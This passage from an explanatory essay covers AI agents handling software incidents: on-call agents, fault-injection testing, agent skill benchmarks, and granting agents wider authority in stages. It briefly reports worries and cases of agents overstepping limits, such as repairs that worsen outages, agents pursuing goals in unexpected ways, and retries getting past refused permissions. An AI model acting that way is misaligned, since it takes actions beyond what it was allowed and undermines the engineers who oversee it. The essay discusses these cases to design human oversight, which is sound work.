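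The proposal is more cautious than its title. In most of Tane's examples, the agent writes a proposed change to the code and explains it, and an engineer approves or rejects it. Tane also recommends a trial in which a team has an agent investigate its noisiest alert every time it fires for two weeks, then counts how often the engineers found anything the agent missed. This is a fair test of routine work, but the noisiest alert is almost by definition the most familiar one, so the trial includes hardly any of the cases on which the two sides disagree.

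Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many incidents but worries about those they can't. To make repairs without a person, agents need permission to change live systems. They might page an engineer only after their repairs had made things worse, and the engineer might then have to stop them from attempting more. Hochstein gives no example of this happening to an on-call team, and relies instead on the earlier accidents with automation and an OpenAI talk about security incidents in which agents pursued their goals in ways no human colleague would have.

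The dispute is largely about whether an agent can tell that a problem is novel. If it can, it will page a person in time under Tane's rule. The Princeton results support Hochstein here, because agents have improved least consistently at telling failures from successes. But those results measured confidence in finished tasks, and an agent on call gets feedback while it works. If a repair visibly fails, the agent has a strong reason to stop, so the dangerous incidents are those in which a harmful repair appears to succeed.

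*Claude on call*, published by Anthropic, which sells AI agents, describes how Claude responds first when the company's software builds and tests fail. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most of its fixes are proposed changes that the engineer on call reviews, and the starter kit Anthropic offers other companies is read-only. A separate agent can release new features gradually and withdraw them automatically if something goes wrong. *Claude on call* reports that Claude's first diagnosis is sometimes wrong but doesn't give an error rate, and it covers failures that mainly affect Anthropic's own engineers.

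Anthropic's arrangement can also supplement the agent's judgment with fixed rules in its instructions, such as paging an engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release. Papapanagiotou (2025), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, proposes a similar limit on repairs. Agents can read anything, but before making any change they must show a preview, give a reason and get a person's confirmation.

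These limits address much of Hochstein's worry, because an agent that can't change anything can't make the incident worse. They also give up some of the speed Tane wants, and if many incidents happen at once, the confirmations can form a backlog like the one at the hosting company. A team could let agents make reversible repairs alone, and page an engineer after two failed repairs or 15 minutes, however confident the agent is. The engineer also needs a switch that removes the agents' access to live systems. In the case of the truncated backup, no repair fails and the error rate stays normal, so a separate check, such as the count of orders, would also have to page someone.

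## Can testing and experience prepare an agent for surprises?

A team can find out how its agent responds to an outage before a real one happens by breaking something on purpose and watching. Between incidents, the team can use the record of past work to improve the agent's procedures. Both methods help most with problems that resemble ones somebody has already met or imagined.

### Breaking things on purpose

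Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure in one part of a system to see what the rest does. *When Messages Go Wrong*, a 2026 paper on faults in communication between agents, explains that engineers do this because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them in live use.

The streaming company Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines in the live service. It runs only during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, report that Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive losing a machine. Once a month, the company also rehearsed losing an entire region of Amazon's data centres.

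A chaos experiment starts with a measure of normal service. Netflix counts how many people start a video each second. Engineers predict that a fault won't change that number, inject the fault for a small group of users, and compare them with a control group. For example, they might disable the service that remembers where each viewer stopped. Videos should then start from the beginning, but people should start as many as before. This measure can reveal damage that nobody predicted, because it doesn't depend on which component fails. Netflix changes its software hundreds of times a day, so Basiri and colleagues recommend automating and repeating the experiments.

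The online shop could run similar experiments on a copy of its database and measure completed orders per minute. Its engineers could fill the spare disk, remove the agent's permission to read the backups, or cut a backup in half but leave the success message in place.

The best evidence that exception handling itself needs testing comes from ordinary software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software detected an error that didn't have to be fatal and then handled it incorrectly.

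Many of the mistakes were basic. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error or only logged it, shut down the whole cluster in response to too broad a class of errors, or still contained a note such as "TODO". In another 23%, the code was so wrong that a test that ran it, or a more careful review, would have exposed the problem.

GitLab's rejected backup warnings fit this pattern. If someone had made a backup fail on purpose, they could have noticed that no warning arrived.

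Yuan and colleagues' figures don't show that explicit faults are the main danger for agents. Of the 44 failures in their sample that produced an incorrect result, only one was catastrophic, but a wrong result can do serious harm without affecting most users. The sample also came from databases of software bugs, which leave out many configuration mistakes.

Developers had already tested these systems with random error injection but still missed the failures. About 77% of the failures required more than one event, usually in a particular order. But 90% required no more than three events, and 98% required no more than three machines, so a small test system can reproduce most of them if someone tries the right sequence.

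### Replaying one fault

An agent may take a different route each time it does a task, so a developer who adds a fix and sees a better result can't be sure that the fix caused it. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a free tool from July 2026, makes the comparison fairer:

1. The agent does a task normally, and AgentCheck records every response from its tools.
2. The agent does the task again with the recorded responses, except that AgentCheck changes one of them. If the agent makes a new call, the call goes to the real tool.
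3. The developer adds a fix, and the agent faces the same fault again.

Fixed rules then decide whether the agent passed. Developers can connect their own agents and tools or use the 120 scenarios supplied, which cover 12 types of fault. Mazumder and Lia ran these scenarios on four models:

| Model | Tool failures (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Malicious content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
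| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Bad data caused the most trouble for every model. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, with the year in a separate field. Gemini and Llama presented it as current, while the other two models found a 2024 figure. All the models except DeepSeek-V4-Pro date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

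Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest model. The table gives the number of scenarios it passed out of ten:

| Fault | No fix | Automatic retry | All fixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Out-of-date data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Empty result with no error | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retries resolved every timeout, but they also got past every refused permission, which they would rarely do in real use. AgentCheck changes only one response, so a retry receives an unaltered one. The retry results therefore apply only to temporary faults.

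In the timeout scenarios, all the fixes together did worse than retries alone, which suggests that fixes can interfere with one another. But ten scenarios are too few to be sure, and scores varied even without any fix. Llama passed eight of the ten server-error scenarios in one part of the study and five in another.

Mazumder and Lia warn that a confirmed fix covers one fault in one scenario and doesn't certify that an agent is safe. AgentCheck also injects only one fault at a time, although most of the failures in Yuan and colleagues' study occurred only after several events.

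### Skills written after experience

Models that wrote skills before trying a task usually did worse with them. Several studies from 2026 let models gain experience first.

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt tasks in five fields, including spreadsheets, software repair and web search. Five models then wrote skills from records of those attempts. Each of the six models then tried new tasks in the same field, using a skill based on its own attempts. The skill raised the success rate in 75% of the 150 combinations and lowered it in 25%. GPT-5.4 gained almost 15 percentage points on spreadsheets with one skill, while Qwen3.5-9B lost almost 6 points in web search with another.

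The model that was best at a job didn't necessarily write the best skill for it. GPT-5.4 scored highest on spreadsheets without a skill, but the spreadsheet skills it wrote helped least on average. Skills drawn only from failed attempts were consistently the worst. A shop that updates its runbook only after failed repairs may therefore omit useful information from successful ones.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 30 groups of six tasks. The tasks in each group share an underlying procedure. An agent attempted three of them, and a separate session received feedback from a checking program and wrote or revised a skill. The skills then stayed fixed while the agent attempted the other three tasks. One hid the need for the procedure in a broader request, one offered a tempting shortcut, and one required several skills at once.

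Averaging the results for the ten models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives:

| What the agent had | Original tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 40.1% | 34.7% |
| Skills written after the first attempt and revised after failures | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| Condensed records of earlier attempts | 48.2% | 37.6% |

The skills helped agents repeat the original tasks, but eight of the ten models did worse on the harder tasks with the skills than without them. The average loss was small, and revising the skills after every attempt removed it. Still, despite the agents' experience of each procedure and feedback on it, their skills gave them no advantage when circumstances changed.

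Human-written skills were no safer when they covered only the basic case. Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in one set of skills, and using that set without revision lowered success on the harder tasks for seven of the ten models. A runbook that works well for ordinary incidents can evidently make an unusual one harder to handle.

These two studies tested different things, so their seemingly conflicting results on whether experience helps may be compatible. Huang and colleagues drew the practice and test tasks from the same collection, while Lei and colleagues deliberately changed the conditions. Both results make sense if skills from experience mainly help with tasks like those practiced, as ordinary practice did in AGNI's training experiments.

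### Is it better to keep the records?

In Lei and colleagues' study, agents did better with records of earlier attempts than with skills summarized from those records, probably because the summaries left out useful details. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference. Agents worked through sequences of 100 tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare, and received feedback after each task. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.469 out of 1 when they started each task afresh, 0.585 when they kept the earlier conversation and feedback, and 0.582 when they also maintained a set of skills.

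Most of the benefit therefore came from remembering the earlier work. The written skills tended to help when a task had one exact answer and to hurt on open-ended tasks, perhaps because agents stuck too closely to an earlier solution. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) likewise found that learned skills could hurt on open-ended tasks. Its best method improved results only about 45% as much as human-written skills did.

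A short skill still has a practical advantage for the shop, because an engineer can review it before the next incident but is unlikely to reread a thousand logs. The shop could keep both and link each instruction in the skill to the records behind it.

A reviewer shouldn't rely on how sensible a skill sounds, though. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, and only 15.8% of the time when the two skills differed in effect by at least five points. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% when they told it to look for descriptions of how things fail, specific actions, and warnings against dangerous actions. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers found these features by studying the same pairs. But adding the features to the instructions for skill writers improved results in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55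 points on average.

### Rehearsing a known task

Some of the largest gains came from systems that were given the task before they prepared for it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 without skills, 61.4% with skills it found in a large public collection, and 65.5% after refining those skills. To refine them, the agent attempted the same task, judged its own answer without access to the official checks, and rewrote the skills before starting again.

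Part of that last gain may therefore come from rehearsing the task. When the agent had to refine each skill without being given the task, it reached 63.3%. Rehearsal can also lower performance. On SkillsBench, Kimi K2.5 fell from 33.5% to 26.7% in one setting, possibly because it misjudged which skills were useful. Refinement also helped little when the collection contained no closely relevant skills, so it seems to improve existing knowledge more than it adds missing knowledge.

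*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the missing knowledge online. The system reads a task, searches public documentation, writes a skill, and tests it against facts it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset. It revises the skill up to three times and never has access to the official checks. On SkillsBench, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 43.6% and GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 42.1%, close to the results with human-written skills.

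Another system in the same comparison, *AutoSkill* (2026), adds, merges or discards skills to avoid duplicates. GPT-5.2 scored 11.2% with AutoSkill, less than half its score without skills. Yan and colleagues tested this rival system themselves, so their setup may not have suited it. Even so, a method for improving skills can make an agent much worse.

The shop's agent could rehearse a planned job, such as moving to a new database, by trying it on a copy and correcting the runbook before the real move. But it can't learn from public documentation that the shop's mail server rejects backup warnings, and nobody can rehearse an incident without knowing what it will be.

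### Why fixes run out

After the truncated backup, the shop's engineers would sensibly add a check on backup size. The check would catch the next truncated backup, but not a full-sized one with forty scrambled orders. Each fix removes one kind of surprise, and the missing-mass estimate suggests that many rare kinds may remain.

Each new exception can also conflict with the existing ones, as the instruction to delete old backups did. A runbook with 30 exceptions has 435 pairs that might interact, and adding another creates 30 more. Lei and colleagues saw a related problem when they forced agents to add more files to their skills. The larger collections often didn't improve success on the harder tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 35.6% with no skills to 27.8%.

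The shop can limit this damage by replaying its past incidents after every change to the runbook. It should also remove instructions it no longer needs, such as a workaround for a backup program it has replaced. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, includes retirement as a normal part of a skill's life cycle.

Fault injection has a similar limit, because someone has to choose the faults. Basiri and colleagues suggest starting with the causes of past outages and adding anything else that might disrupt the service. A model can lengthen the list, as AGNI does, but testing the listed faults, even in combination, will not reveal a fault missing from the list.

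The shop can better judge how ready the agent is for surprises by holding some incidents back. Suppose the agent gets the runbook as it stood at the end of June and has to use it on every kind of incident that first appeared between July and December. At three new kinds a month, that gives 18 cases that the runbook's writers hadn't seen. The test is fair only if the agent can't read the later logs or the repairs that followed.

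### Widening an agent's authority

Live use will still bring cases that no test included, so it makes sense to limit what an agent can do at first. The shop could start by letting its agent recommend repairs for a person to carry out, then let it make reversible changes, such as restoring to a separate copy, and only later let it change the live database. A company with many agents could also give wider permissions to a few of them and compare their results with the rest, much as Netflix tests changes on some of its users.

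The overall success rate is a poor guide to when the agent is ready for more authority. Suppose the agent handles 200 incidents in four months, and the engineers record which ones are of a new kind:

| Type of incident | Incidents | Handled well | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 188 | 186 | 98.9% |
| New kind | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| All | 200 | 195 | 97.5% |

"Handled well" includes stopping or asking a person when that was the right response. The agent mishandled a quarter of the new kinds of cases, even though its overall rate looks excellent. With only 12 such cases, the true failure rate for new kinds could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%.

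By the rule of three, the agent would need to handle about 30 new kinds of repair in a row without a failure before the shop could be reasonably confident that its failure rate on them was below 10%. At three new kinds a month, that would take ten months, however many routine repairs it completed successfully. In the meantime, the shop could let the agent make reversible changes, because mistakes in those would do little harm. Letting it act alone only on familiar kinds of repair would be riskier, since it might mistake a new kind for a familiar one.

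The shop can also use the running count of new kinds of incident to decide when to take authority back. If the count jumps from three a month to ten after the shop changes its database product, the old record no longer applies. If it suddenly falls to zero, the agent may be failing to notice new kinds, so a person should check a random sample of the repairs the agent logged as routine. A new model version doesn't change which incidents occur, but it can change how the agent handles them, so the shop would need to rebuild that part of the record.

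Wider authority can also create new kinds of failure. An agent that only recommends repairs can't overwrite the live database, so its record at that stage is no evidence of whether it would. The count of failures should therefore start again at each stage.

Gradual release can also miss problems that appear only at scale, like Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests. A company that plans to run 60 agents needs to know what happens when all 60 request help at once, and it can simulate that surge while only a few are in live use.
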